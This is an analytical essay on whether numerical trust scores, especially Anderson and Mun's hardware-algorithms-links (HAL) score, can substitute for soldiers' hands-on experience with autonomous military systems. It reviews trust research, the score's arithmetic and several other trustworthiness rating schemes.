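# Trust scores as a substitute for operational experience in adopting autonomous military systems

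## How soldiers come to trust a machine, and why first-hand experience is costly

Autonomous military systems are vehicles, aircraft, vessels and software that carry out parts of a mission without a person directing every step. Armed forces want them for work that is dangerous, or too fast or too long for people to do well. Whether soldiers use such a machine depends largely on whether they trust it, and they seem to gain that trust mostly by using it or by hearing from comrades who have. Soldiers have no such experience with a new system. In *Technology Trust*, a paper from the US Naval Postgraduate School, Anderson and Mun (2021) proposed that a numerical trust score could replace some of the missing experience.

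In one design for resupply convoys, soldiers ride only in the lead truck and unmanned trucks follow. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, cite an estimate by researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, that this would put 37 percent fewer soldiers at risk than current practice. Suppose the Army offers such trucks to a transport company. The soldiers in the lead truck need to know what the trucks behind them will do at an obstacle, but nobody in the company has ever seen one encounter an obstacle. They have to decide whether to use the trucks before they have the evidence they would normally rely on. If they refuse, soldiers will keep driving the other trucks and remain at risk.

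### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a user's willingness to depend on a system in a risky situation because the user expects it to perform. Anderson and Mun found that writers in several disciplines use "trust" and "confidence" almost interchangeably, except that trust involves a decision with something at stake. Trustworthiness consists of the machine's properties that would justify the user's expectation, regardless of what any user believes. Reliance is whether people switch the system on and act on its output.

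Researchers disagree about whether trust is an attitude or a willingness to act. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, a much-cited review from 2004, treat it as an attitude and use a model from social psychology to distinguish it from behaviour. In this model, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator may trust a machine and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. A soldier may also use a machine she doesn't trust because her commander has ordered her to. Usage counts and trust questionnaires are therefore poor substitutes for each other.

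Calibrated trust is trust that matches how well the system performs in the conditions at hand. Lee and See give civilian examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted an automated navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators distrusted new automated controllers and rejected them, losing much of their potential benefit.

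Calibration also involves more than the overall level of trust. Lee and See use the word *specificity* for trust that distinguishes between a machine's functions and between the situations it works in. A driver with specific trust might rely on the following truck on a paved road but watch it closely in dust. In *Trusting machine intelligence*, Mayer (2023) describes calibration as constantly evaluating the machine and adjusting how much to trust it. He also argues that miscalibration is least dangerous in data analysis, more dangerous in autonomous vehicles and weapons, and most dangerous in software that advises commanders.

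### Two ways of coming to trust

Anderson and Mun began by informally interviewing a small group of serving soldiers and veterans who had deployed with technology that could hurt them if it failed. They considered hands-on experience critical, and gave a technology's reputation within the team as much weight as their own experience. They liked simple equipment with only the features the mission needed, and they turned down new systems in favour of older ones they already trusted. Several had suffered significant injuries when technology failed, which Anderson and Mun acknowledge may have biased their answers. Anderson and Mun do not report how many people took part. The interviews are a reasonable source of hypotheses, but they can't establish how common these attitudes are.

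Anderson and Mun drew on research on trust between people to interpret the interviews. In a 2002 paper on small military teams, Adams and Webb described two processes by which one person comes to trust another. Adams, Waldherr and Sartori (2008) made the same distinction in *Trust in Teams Scale, Trust in Leaders Scale*, a manual written for the Canadian military. *Person-based* trust develops through prolonged direct contact, as people judge each other's skill, integrity and concern. *Category-based* trust needs no contact. People automatically trust someone because of that person's rank, role, reputation or group membership. Anderson and Mun applied the distinction to machines, renaming the first kind experience-based trust, which users form through repeated direct use, and the second reason-based trust, which they form from information, reputation or category. Initial trust, which a user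 has before first use, is therefore wholly reason-based. They expect it to be weaker than experience-based trust, though experience may strengthen it.

Trusting a stranger because he wears a sergeant's stripes involves very little reasoning. It works, where it does, because an army has procedures for deciding who becomes a sergeant. Lee and See make the same point about engineers, whom people trust because of the education and regulation behind the role, often knowing nothing about the individual. A label can be informative about its holder if the institution that awards it has checked the holder properly, but people may trust the holder even if it has not.

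Category-based trust is normal in armies, partly because soldiers often have limited experience of one another. Adams and colleagues surveyed 220 members of teams in a Canadian battalion. Only 9 percent reported no change of personnel in their team during the previous year, and 29 percent reported more than seven. Most had done field exercises with their current team, but 89 percent had never been on operations with it. Soldiers already depend on people they have not seen in action, which makes it less strange to ask them to do the same with a machine.

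The idea that trust deepens through stages comes largely from research on couples. In 1985 the psychologists John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna argued that trust in a partner starts with predictability (the partner behaves consistently), moves on to dependability (the partner is a reliable person) and ends in faith that the partner will care in situations the couple has not yet faced. Lee and See found a similar progression in a study of workers adapting to new technology. The workers began with trial and error, came to understand how the technology operated and finally made a leap of faith.

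This is a weak basis for a theory of soldiers and robots. In *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, Rempel now calls the original study "seriously under-powered", meaning that it had too few participants for firm conclusions, and says he would treat its results as preliminary. He stands by the theory, in which trust belongs to one particular relationship and does not simply reflect how trusting a person is in general. If trust in machines works the same way, the trust one squad has worked to build in its robot will not fully transfer to the next squad. The soldiers' heavy emphasis on team reputation suggests that some of it will.

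Rempel also distinguishes low trust, where people have no firm expectation either way, from distrust, where they confidently expect a bad outcome. The transport company doesn't yet know what to expect from its new trucks, so its trust is low. Someone injured by an earlier machine may feel sure that the next one will fail, and a trust score seems less likely to change that person's mind.

### The technology acceptance model

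Much research on why people take up new tools uses the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis published in 1989. Its two main inputs, measured by questionnaire, are *perceived usefulness*, which is how far a person believes a technology would improve their job performance, and *perceived ease of use*, which is how far they believe using it would be free of effort. Researchers use the answers to predict whether the person intends to use the technology. The model is easy to apply and works before anyone has touched the product, so it is attractive for studying equipment that a force has not yet fielded.

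The model is limited because it measures intentions. A soldier who reports an intention in a classroom has not yet had to act on it in bad weather, with a flat battery or under a commander who prefers the old way. Anderson and Mun themselves cite experimental work from 2002 in which the model's variables did not predict continued use after initial acceptance. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), a paper on how companies take up AI, notes that critics two decades ago faulted adoption research for stopping at first use, and that later research still relied on surveys.

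*People, IT, and Structuration (PIS)* (2026) points out that the model assumes a stable technology that people can evaluate before they adopt it. Autonomous systems that learn change after adoption, so answers about a system's usefulness may describe a version that no longer exists. A user's past experience with the system can become outdated in the same way.

### Who decides, and what experience costs them

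Adoption is a series of decisions by different people, and gaining experience burdens each of them differently. The operator risks physical harm. Anderson and Mun write that in most military scenarios, building trust through experience exposes people to a high risk of injury. They also describe it as slow and expensive, but give no figures for the risk, time or expense.

Much of the burden on the unit and its commander is time. Soldiers learning how a robot behaves have fewer hours for other training, and when they move on, as so many did in the Canadian battalion, the unit loses their experience. A commander who tries the robot on a real mission also puts that mission at risk.

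More money only partly solves the problem of testing autonomous systems. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, concluded in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) that conventional testing cannot cover every input such a system might meet. It recommended simulating thousands of cases, measuring performance statistically, and then running field trials at the edges of the system's range to check that the simulation matched reality. Software that learns needs fresh evaluation throughout its life.

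The acquisition office often commits the money before any ordinary unit has depended on the system, so it has to rely on other people's experience, much of which never reaches it. Anderson and Mun found two main problems in their early research, lost or uncollected data and users' refusal to accept new systems without high initial trust. A squad may spend months finding out where a robot fails, at some danger to itself, and leave no record that a tester or another squad could use.

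### Why the Defense Science Board called trust a barrier

The same study gives the usual official reason for concern about trust. The Defense Science Board argued that a decision to deploy an autonomous system has to rest on trust that the system will perform effectively in its intended use and that using it will not have seriously regrettable unintended consequences. It concluded that without this trust, the Pentagon will adopt autonomous systems only in extreme cases, such as missions that nobody can perform any other way. Military users have more reason to hesitate than warehouse operators do, because an enemy will try to deceive or disable the machine. The machine may also sense and reason differently from its human teammates, and may not recognise when it has left the conditions it was designed for.

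This is the judgement of an expert panel that heard briefings on existing programmes. It did not measure how many systems military units had turned down, or why. It had concluded that the department must speed up its use of autonomy, so it had a motive to look for obstacles. Yet the board did not treat soldiers' reluctance as a mistake to correct. It warned that either too much or too little trust would lead to misapplication, and most of its remedies concern the machine: better design, continuous testing, and teams that attack the system as an enemy would. Anderson and Mun quote its call to build trust "while also improving the trustworthiness" of autonomous capabilities, but a score that acts only on users does not make the machine more trustworthy.

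The Defense Science Board proposed something close to a trust score. Human teammates would receive a history of the system's training and competencies, and could judge the system by it much as soldiers judge a new colleague by rank and service record. This would support reason-based trust. As an alternative, the board suggested that people and machines rehearse missions together, which would build experience.

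### Two things a surrogate could replace

A surrogate is a measure that people use in place of another that is harder or slower to obtain. Calling a trust score a surrogate for experience can mean two different things, because experience has two effects. It makes soldiers more or less willing to depend on the machine. It also provides information about the machine, such as how often it gets stuck, what causes sensor errors and how much warning it gives before it fails. In ordinary use the two effects occur together, so people seldom need to separate them.

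A score can make soldiers more willing to use a machine without teaching them how it behaves. Suppose an office assigns the convoy trucks 90 out of 100 without testing them. If the soldiers believe the number, they may become more willing to use the trucks, perhaps as willing as a month of driving would have made them, but they will have learned nothing about what happens at an obstacle. If a test team instead writes an accurate and detailed account of every failure in 500 trials, the report will contain much of what experience would have taught, but it may leave the soldiers as reluctant as they were.

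The two meanings also need different evidence. Researchers can test whether a score replaces the effect on willingness by showing it to only some users and comparing how many in each group want the system. To test whether it replaces the information, they have to compare the score with how the system later performs in conditions like those its users will face. The first test doesn't show whether the score is informative, and if the score is wrong, a strong effect on willingness makes matters worse.

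Too little trust in a new machine is less likely to correct itself than too much. Soldiers who trust it too much will use it and discover their mistake, possibly by getting hurt, while those who trust it too little won't use it and so never get the experience that would have changed their minds. This is the best argument for trying to raise initial trust, but it applies only to machines that are worth using.

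Anderson and Mun hypothesise that a score can influence how initial trust forms, and that a probability-based prediction of risk can measure trust in a technology. They also want the score to help collect users' experience, which would in time supply real information. But their planned experiment, which uses a score for a system's hardware, algorithms and links, tests willingness, because it varies what people read and then asks whether they intend to use the system. They describe the effect of a score that carries inaccurate information as significant, but leave it outside the scope of their work.

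## The proposal to score hardware, algorithms and links

The soldiers and veterans whose interviews started the project were bomb-disposal technicians, according to Anderson and Mun's slides for a research symposium in May 2019. Such technicians have good reason to be careful in choosing robots, because if a robot stops working beside a bomb, somebody may have to walk up to the bomb instead. In a later version of the paper, published in *Learning While Doing* (2021), an issue of the Defense Acquisition University's research journal, Anderson and Mun write that failing technology had injured most of the technicians in the group.

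Besides experience, reputation and simplicity, the technicians mentioned motivation, and they thought a personal stake in the mission was the key to learning new equipment. Anderson and Mun drew on these themes and a review of 93 articles to argue for a trust score.

### From two problems to three hypotheses

Anderson and Mun wanted the score to address two problems they had found, users' refusal of unfamiliar systems and the loss of experience data. Each problem makes the other worse, because a robot that nobody uses leaves no record, and without a record it is hard to persuade the next team to use it. But a score can only pass on experience that somebody has already had and written down, so it cannot help the first teams that receive a robot.

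Anderson and Mun's account of the score's purpose also changed. In the 2019 paper, they wanted faster adoption because rival countries were deploying commercial technology and American research budgets were shrinking. In their slides from the same year, they added that too much trust may expose technicians to more danger. By May 2021, their slides described the problem only as technology being rejected for lack of trust. If a robot were bad, a score meant to calibrate trust should lead technicians to reject it, but anyone measuring the speed of adoption would see that as a failure.

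The proposal's central hypothesis comes from research on organisations. Anderson and Mun take from a 1996 book by Kramer and Tyler the idea that people who cannot get to know each other rely on reputation as a proxy for direct knowledge. A number summarising other people's experience with a machine might serve the same purpose. Anderson and Mun therefore predict that an experience-based proxy will influence users' tendency to trust or distrust, but they don't predict in which direction. A low score that reduced technicians' trust would confirm the hypothesis, as would a high score that increased it, even if the score were invented, provided that people believed it.

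They next hypothesize that greater personal motivation will increase acceptance. Whether this is true does not depend on the existence of a trust score, and none of their planned experiments varied motivation.

The last hypothesis relies on *lazy-user theory*, which Tétard and Collan put forward in 2009 (the version for DAU's journal also uses the name efficient-user theory). According to this theory, people choose whichever technology gets the job done with the least effort, so they may pass over a more capable machine because an older one is easier to understand. The hypothesis is that a proxy will weaken this tendency by making users more literate in technology.

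This is the least convincing step in the argument. A score can save a technician the effort of finding out how a robot works, which is close to the opposite of teaching him. If the score does change his choice, it may be because reading it took the least effort. A preference for simple equipment is also not always laziness, since a machine with fewer functions may have fewer ways of failing, which matters to people who work next to explosives.

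### Eighty-six terms and a model

To see what a score might contain, Anderson and Mun collected 86 terms from the literature on trust in people and machines. The list is alphabetical and mixes "stability", "robust" and "faults" with "hope", "fear", "altruism" and "likeable". They call the list a nomological network, a term from psychology for a map of how concepts and their measurements relate, but they don't group the terms or draw any connections between them.

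They propose sorting the terms into *attributes* of the machine, such as its speed, power or processing capability, and *factors* of the situation, such as the risk or the time to operate. Attributes would make up the proxy, while factors would help to measure users' trust. They left the question of which terms matter to future experiments, and by October 2019 Anderson and Mun had moved that work outside the scope of the study, so the list never determined what went into the score. A score made only of attributes also leaves out operating conditions, although a robot that moves well on a road may not move at all in mud.

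Anderson and Mun also left supply chains, a vendor's past performance and the security of hardware, software and networks out of scope, though they call them important. In war an enemy looks for weak radio links, so a trust score that ignores security leaves out something soldiers badly need to know.

The score fits into a simple model of how trust forms. A user inquires about a machine, weighs the risk and predicts how the machine will perform, which produces reason-based trust. Direct experience then produces experience-based trust, and what the user learns informs later judgements. The score contributes to reason-based trust, before the user has any experience with the machine. It summarises other people's experience and never becomes the user's own.

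Anderson and Mun link the two kinds of trust to rationalists such as Descartes, who held that knowledge comes from reason, and empiricists such as Locke, who held that it comes from experience. They credit Kant with a synthesis, but concede that they lack a method for integrating the two kinds of trust. For example, a technician whose robot has a score of 240 and has just got stuck two mornings in a row would find no rule in the model for how far to lower his opinion of it.

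### The HAL score

The score's division into hardware, algorithms and links (HAL) came from Anderson's teaching. He spent ten years teaching digital design and computer architecture to third-year engineering students, who struggled to see how a computer's many parts make up a usable whole, so he began to compare the parts to a human body. Hardware, meaning the processor and circuits, corresponds to the body, with its brain and nervous system. Algorithms, which include data and the operating system, correspond to thought. Links, the machine's inputs and outputs, correspond to the senses.

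Anderson and Mun report that students became better at describing a computer, from its circuits up to its operating system, but they give no figures and mention no comparison class. Even if the students did improve, understanding how a computer's parts fit together does not help them predict whether a particular computer will break down.

In 2021 Anderson and Mun connected the analogy with the Human Processor Model, which Card and colleagues published in 1983. That model uses technology to explain the human body and measure its performance. Anderson and Mun asked whether the body could instead be used to explain technology and measure trust. But calling a robot's sensors its senses only names them and doesn't produce a measurement the way timing a person at a task does.

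The analogy concerns how a briefing arranges information and does not require the robot to look human. Anderson and Mun call it category-based anthropomorphism to mark that difference. They cite cases in which human likeness led people to trust a machine too much.

They proposed scoring each category from 0 to 100 and adding the three scores with equal weights, for a maximum of 300. They wanted military users to find the format familiar, so they copied it from the US Marine Corps Physical Fitness Test, in which pull-ups, crunches and a three-mile run each earn up to 100 points.

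But Anderson and Mun don't specify which attributes count towards the HAL score, how to measure them or how many points a measurement earns. Their slides comparing it with the fitness test name the test's events, while each HAL heading has only the placeholders "Attribute (a)", "Attribute (b)" and "Attribute (c)". Two people scoring the same robot could therefore reach quite different totals. The familiar format could even do harm, because a Marine who sees a number out of 300 may assume that it was measured in the same way as his own fitness score.

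The closest thing to a list of attributes is a questionnaire covering 14 possible losses, which Anderson and Mun published in October 2019. The hardware items are losses of endurance, power, agility and speed. The algorithm items are the loss of different modes of control, bad memory and a slow processor. The link items are losses of imagery, environmental data, navigation, and communication in each direction. Participants rated the risk each loss would pose. Their answers could measure how much a failure matters to users but not how often it happens, and a prediction requires both.

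The categories are also inconsistent. In the body analogy the processor is hardware, but the questionnaire puts "bad processor" under algorithms. If scorers disagree about where a fault belongs, they may count it twice or miss it.

### What a score like a credit score would need

Besides drawing on the fitness test, Anderson and Mun wanted a formula similar to that of the FICO score, a widely used American credit score that they describe as an "odds-based prediction of risk". When they reissued the paper two years later, they changed "odds-based" to "probability-based". The change makes little difference, since odds convert easily to a probability. Odds of 20 to 1 on success mean 20 successes for every failure, so the probability of failure is 1 in 21.

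The two models do not fit together easily. A fitness test awards points under rules that a committee can simply decide on. A credit score is a prediction, and events can prove it wrong. The usual form of such a score is:

score = offset + factor × ln(odds of success)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The factor determines how many points double the odds, and the offset is the score at even odds. Suppose a score of 200 means odds of 20 to 1 and every 20 points double the odds. The factor is then 20 ÷ ln 2, or about 28.9, and the offset is 200 − 28.9 × ln 20, or about 113.6. A robot that scores 240 has 40 points more than 200, which doubles the odds twice, to 80 to 1.

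| Score | Odds of success | Predicted failure |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 10 to 1 | 9.1% |
| 200 | 20 to 1 | 4.8% |
| 220 | 40 to 1 | 2.4% |
| 240 | 80 to 1 | 1.2% |
| 300 | 640 to 1 | 0.16% |

A commander could use this scale. A robot that scores 240 would be expected to fail in about 12 of a thousand missions, compared with 48 for one that scores 200. The HAL score as proposed does not link a 40-point gain to any particular change in the failure rate.

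The hard part is finding the odds. A lender has files on large numbers of past borrowers, which record their circumstances when they applied and whether they repaid. Statisticians use the files to fit a model, typically a logistic regression:

ln(odds) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The x's are the borrower's characteristics, and the b's are the weights that best fit how borrowers later behaved. Multiplying each term by the factor converts it to points. So a credit score can also be a simple sum, but its weights come from recorded outcomes.

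A HAL score of this kind would need the same sort of file for robots. Testers would have to measure each robot's attributes before a trial, record whether it succeeded, and keep some trials back to check the predictions. They would first have to define success. Anderson and Mun define risk as a situation in which misplaced trust may lead to physical harm, but a mission can also fail without hurting anyone. A robot can fail by stopping short of a mine or by setting it off beside its crew, and a crew deciding where to stand would want a score that distinguished between the two.

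Lenders' files also lack data on how the applicants they turned away would have repaid. Military records would have a similar gap. If commanders send a robot only on missions that look easy, its record will be good, and a score fitted to that record will be too high for difficult missions.

Where the data exist, an odds-based score has the advantage that the technician whose robot got stuck twice can calculate how far to lower it. If the robot's score of 240 came from 81 comparable trials, with 80 successes and one failure, two more failures would make the record 80 to 3, or about 27 to 1, and lower the score to 208. If the 240 came from 810 trials with ten failures, two more would lower it only to 235. The technician can't distinguish these cases by the score alone, so he would also need to know how many trials it was based on.

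Anderson and Mun published no outcome data of this kind for HAL. They meant HAL to resemble a credit score but never fitted a formula.

### Adding up three parts

Without fitted weights, the proposal leaves users with the simple sum. A soldier might well read a subscore as the percentage of missions on which that part of the robot works, though Anderson and Mun do not define it this way. On that reading, if a mission needs all three parts and they fail independently, the chance of success is the three percentages multiplied together.

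A robot with subscores of 100, 100 and 40 has the same total, 240, as a robot with three subscores of 80, but the first succeeds 40 percent of the time and the second 51 percent. A robot with three subscores of 75 totals only 225, yet it succeeds 42 percent of the time, slightly more often than the robot with one weak part. A robot with perfect hardware, perfect algorithms and dead links scores 200, two-thirds of the maximum, and never succeeds.

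The sum predicts mission success much better when every part is good. A system with subscores of 95, 95 and 95 totals 285 and succeeds on 86 percent of missions, while one with 100, 100 and 85 has the same total and succeeds on 85 percent. In this range the points missing from 300 roughly equal the percentage of missions that fail. Users could still misread 285 out of 300 as a 95 percent chance of success. But the sum is most misleading when one part is bad, which is when a technician most needs a warning.

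Parts do not always fail independently, either. A flat battery can stop the processor and the radio together. Robots with the same subscores can therefore succeed at different rates. If a robot needs all three parts and each works on 80 percent of missions, it succeeds on 80 percent of missions when the parts always fail together, but on only 40 percent when no two ever fail on the same mission.

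Anderson and Mun treat the equal weights as provisional and leave future research to find weights that reflect each part's effect on trust. In any weighted sum, though, a strong part can make up for a useless one, so better weights would not solve the problem. Multiplying the subscores would avoid this, and showing the lowest subscore next to the total would at least reveal it. Basing the weights on trust is also questionable. A score meant to inform soldiers needs weights that reflect performance, because if soldiers overvalue speed, weights based on trust will build that mistake into the score.

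### What the proposal takes for granted

A trust score can replace operational experience only if a machine's attributes predict its performance. Some attributes plausibly do. For example, a robot with a short battery life will fail on long missions, and operators can know this without seeing it fail. But other failures come from how software interacts with its surroundings, and measuring attributes one at a time may not reveal them.

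Under the proposal, one score must also suit many missions. In DAU's journal, the two researchers describe HAL as an "invariant" hierarchy. They also hope for a workforce that can judge a technology for a given operational scenario, but the score doesn't account for the scenario. A driver who relies on the following truck on a paved road but watches it in dust would need at least two scores. Which parts matter also depends on the job, since a robot that a technician steers by cable can work without a radio.

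Users would also have to believe the score. The technicians' respect for team reputation is mildly encouraging, but that reputation comes from people they know, while a HAL score might come from an acquisition office or the manufacturer. Anderson and Mun cite a 2002 experiment in which trust in a vendor's past technology did not carry over to acceptance of its later products, so a manufacturer's reputation may not do much to make users trust a new robot.

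Finally, the score has to be accurate, and the decision to leave inaccurate proxies out of scope weakens the proposal most on this point. That decision is reasonable for a first experiment on persuasion, but much harder to accept in a substitute for experience. Using a robot tends to correct a technician who overrates it, whereas a wrong score stays wrong until somebody records enough outcomes to correct it. Anderson and Mun designed the score for newcomers, who have no experience of their own and so are the least able to doubt it.

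### Three planned experiments

In their 2019 paper, Anderson and Mun planned a single comparison between participants who would see a trust metric and participants who would not. All participants would judge three systems with different levels of control: tethered, remote-controlled and autonomous. In their slides for the same symposium, they divided the work into three experiments.

Experiment 1 was a questionnaire for people who had not yet used the systems. It would compare information sorted under the HAL headings with unsorted information, and ask how important various attributes were and whether participants would accept each system. Bomb-disposal technicians of the I Marine Expeditionary Force had completed it by May 2019. Experiment 2, another questionnaire, was to follow field testing in late fiscal year 2019 and capture the experience-based trust needed to build the proxy. Experiment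 3, still under development, would show people hypothetical HAL scores and test whether they influenced initial trust.

The sequence is sensible, but experiment 2 could not have produced a credit-style score by itself. A questionnaire after a field test records how far experienced users trust a robot, so a score built from their answers would predict what users will think of it. Newcomers might find that useful, as they would a colleague's opinion, but it would not estimate the robot's odds of success. Testers would have had to log each success and failure, along with the conditions, to estimate those odds.

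Because its scores were invented, Experiment 3 could test only whether a score affected technicians' willingness to adopt the robot. It was well suited to that test because technicians saw different scores for the same machine. If those who saw 270 wanted the robot more than those who saw 150, the score would have caused the difference.

Anderson and Mun soon dropped the score from the research. In their October 2019 report, they reworded the main hypothesis so that the surrogate for experience was now the way a briefing presents technical information. They used the HAL headings "without any associated 'score'" because, they said, field experimentation had not taken place. The same report includes results from a field test, so presumably this was true when they ran the classroom phase.

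Anderson and Mun's work led to Anderson's doctoral dissertation in March 2021, which also concerns how information is presented and the level of automation. In May 2021 Anderson and Mun reissued the original proposal, including its hypothesis about a trust score and a schedule that ended in October 2019. Their slides for the 2021 symposium describe a different study, in which no participant received a HAL score. Of the 62 participants, 23 received the vendor's information, 20 received information under the HAL headings and 19 received operational information. Operational information raised acceptance the most.

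## Other trust scores, and the objection that reliability is not trust

Several other groups have proposed ways to rate how far people can trust an autonomous system. *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that researchers have no agreed definition of trustworthiness, which is partly why the schemes rate quite different things. No standard has emerged since, and in July 2026 *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) was still proposing a common scorecard to accompany results on task success. Most of the schemes are meant to help testers and engineers decide what to examine or fix. The HAL score is unusual because its designers wanted it to stand in for experience that a user lacks.

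### Ratings for testers and engineers

Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, describe a "trustworthiness metric" for military systems that contain AI. They presented it at the Systems Engineering Research Center, a US research network, on behalf of the Pentagon office that oversees testing during development. The metric consists of checklists about how a programme designs and builds its system. One has 14 items on the programme's detailed requirements, such as whether end users helped write them, whether they define the hardware's limits, and whether they specify how to replace the AI model. The head of testing fills in this checklist with the programme manager and technical experts, and does so for the last time before writing the test strategy.

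Each answer leads to a recommendation. If the requirements define the hardware's limits, testers should test up to those limits; otherwise they should run the hardware until it fails. If the programme has a procedure for replacing the AI model, an expert reviews the documents; otherwise testers request a demonstration during live testing.

Pomales and Charnetzki call the metric quantitative, but their slides show no points, weights or total. In practice it is a method for planning tests. After a poor answer, testers spend more time with the machine, whereas a poor HAL subscore would give a user a reason to avoid the machine. The metric therefore guides testers in gaining experience and doesn't replace any of it.

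They report no comparison between checklist answers and how systems later performed, and they are looking for partners to validate the recommendations in pilots. Pomales had already written, in slides with a 2023 copyright date, that the same office was looking for four or five programmes to try its guidance on testing AI, at no extra charge.

Security is a small part of those checklists, and Anderson and Mun left it out of HAL altogether. DiLuoffo and Michalson (2021), in *A Survey on Trust Metrics for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, make it their whole subject. They divide a robot into five layers, which are the overall system, hardware, software, AI and supply chain, and would score each from 0 to 1. The scores start from existing scales. The system layer, for example, uses the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, and the supply-chain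 layer uses a defence contractor's ratings of its suppliers. They then adjust each layer for the threat it faces:

trust metric = security level × attacker's reward × damage × likelihood of attack

As written, this formula gives a robot a higher trust score when an attack is more likely. Suppose a layer has a security level of 0.8 and the other three values, including the likelihood of attack, are 0.5 each. The product is 0.1. If an attack becomes certain, the likelihood rises to 1 and the product doubles to 0.2. DiLuoffo and Michalson would rescale the results to run from 0 to 1, but that doesn't change their order. Scorers could fix the problem by entering values for safety from attack instead of exposure to it, though the formula's definitions don't include that instruction.

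DiLuoffo and Michalson combine the layers in a more promising way. They propose a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that feed into it. Unlike HAL's simple sum, such a network can represent a bad supplier that weakens the hardware and the software together. It also provides a rule for revising a rating when new evidence arrives, which the technician with the stuck robot needed. They illustrate it with two circuit boards, one for hobbyists and one from a large American manufacturer, and rate the American board higher "by intuition", citing its maker, supplier ratings and better-documented design.

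Intuition may be enough for two boards, but the probability tables grow quickly. Five hardware levels and four supplier ratings give 20 combinations. Five layers with five levels each, all feeding directly into one overall rating, would give 5⁵, or 3,125. Somebody would have to estimate or guess the probabilities for each combination. DiLuoffo and Michalson would limit the number of direct links to keep the calculation manageable. They leave defining the metrics to future research, so there is no finished score to compare with the record of real attacks.

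Existing security certificates show how a soldier might misread such a rating. DiLuoffo and Michalson describe an operating-system kernel called INTEGRITY that earned one of the highest Common Criteria ratings. The evaluators examined only the kernel's software, not the device drivers, applications or hardware around it. A soldier who saw that rating on a robot would probably assume it covered the whole robot. Certification can also be expensive and slow. According to a 2006 briefing that DiLuoffo and Michalson cite, an evaluation at level 4 of 7 cost $175,000 to $750,000 and took 7 to 24 months.

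### Ratings for buyers and operators

In *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023) come closer to HAL's purpose. They want a simple rating for people who will not read the test reports, such as purchasing managers. From more than 60 papers and standards, they drew eight qualities that a trustworthy system might need: functionality, reliability, robustness, security, compatibility, usability, ethics, and "regulatability" (how easily others can inspect and verify the system).

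Chance and colleagues also review earlier ideas for rating whole systems. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues suggested an index that would let the public compare AI products. Garbuk proposed listing a system's qualities as a vector, with a separate number for each, so that they need not be added up. Wang and colleagues offered 18 formal definitions, covering trust in an entity, trust in an action and a running statistical check on performance. Kaur and colleagues proposed measuring how far a system's output differs from an expert panel's judgement. Chance and colleagues report no test of any of these ideas against later performance or users' decisions.

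In their own scheme, regulators, developers and users first choose which qualities matter for an application and how serious a failure in each would be. Assessors then check every quality against a standard, using methods such as testing, mathematical proof and monitoring in service. The result is a star rating. The lowest rating requires one method of assessment and is good enough only for low-risk uses. The highest requires at least two different methods, full compliance with the standards and extensive work to calibrate users' trust.

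The stars mainly measure how thoroughly assessors have checked a system. Suppose a truck must stop at 95 percent of obstacles. A truck that stops at 96 percent and has passed two kinds of assessment could earn more stars than a truck that stops at 99.9 percent and has passed only one kind. The stars do show how well supported a result is, which is useful and which the HAL score omits. But most people would probably read them as a measure of quality, like a hotel's stars. Chance and colleagues compare their rating to the padlock in a web browser. The padlock shows only that a connection is encrypted, so a fraudulent shop can have one too.

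They also point out that any single total is a problem because good qualities conflict. A self-driving car is safest when it isn't moving, but in a market square full of pedestrians it has to edge towards people to get anywhere. A single total requires a fixed trade-off between progress and safety, and the right trade-off for a market square is surely wrong for a convoy under fire. For technical readers, they would instead chart each quality against its required minimum. Their example is a fictitious swarm of robots, and they present the whole process as a vision that nobody has yet tried.

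Operators' own opinions go into the Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels, which Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022) set out in a paper of that name. The group came from a partnership of the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. They adapted NASA's technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale of how mature a technology is, into two separate scales. Autonomy readiness rates the evidence that the system performs correctly, the realism of its surroundings in tests, the state of its software and how well it works with its operators. Trust readiness depends on who finds its performance acceptable and understandable:

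| Trust level | Who has to be satisfied | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Designer | The concept, then performance of the task |
| 3–4 | Tester | The task, then several conditions, including some that could cause errors |
| 5 | Operator | Simulation |
| 6–7 | Operator | A relevant environment, then an operational one |
| 8 | Operator | Several conditions, including some known to cause errors |
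| 9 | The whole community of operators | The same as level 8 |

Hobbs and colleagues plot the two scales against each other instead of adding them, so high trust with low readiness shows up as overconfidence, and low trust with high readiness as underconfidence. This is an advantage over HAL because it keeps operators' willingness separate from the evidence about the machine.

But most of this scale is based on experience. A system that no operator has tried, even in simulation, can't pass trust level 4, and autonomy level 9 requires successful missions in more than one programme. The levels could pass some of that experience on to other people. A crew new to a system might treat level 8 as a good reputation, much as the bomb-disposal technicians took their team's word. Hobbs and colleagues claim only that accurate levels would improve decisions about programmes and speed up adoption.

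They illustrate the levels with a hypothetical satellite that docks itself, and ask readers to report any real applications, "whether successful or problematic". The criteria appear never to have been applied. Level 7 requires early software prototypes, in the same words as level 3, although level 6 already requires code that meets every standard for flight.

The same paper describes ways of making experience less dangerous, which might help more than a score. Software can choose an action without carrying it out, so that operators can compare its choices with their own. An army could have soldiers drive every truck while the software records what it would have done at each obstacle. NASA introduced AEGIS, a program that picks targets for Mars rovers to study, in similarly cautious steps. Engineers first sent it to the rover *Opportunity* in December 2009, when the rover had been on Mars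 for almost six years and its team could accept more risk. It went into routine use on *Curiosity* in 2016, and NASA then included it in the main mission of *Perseverance*. *Recommendations to Advance Space Trusted Autonomy*, from the same partnership, also calls for better records of anomalies, the sort of data that Anderson and Mun found units were losing.

### Knowing what a machine will do and knowing why

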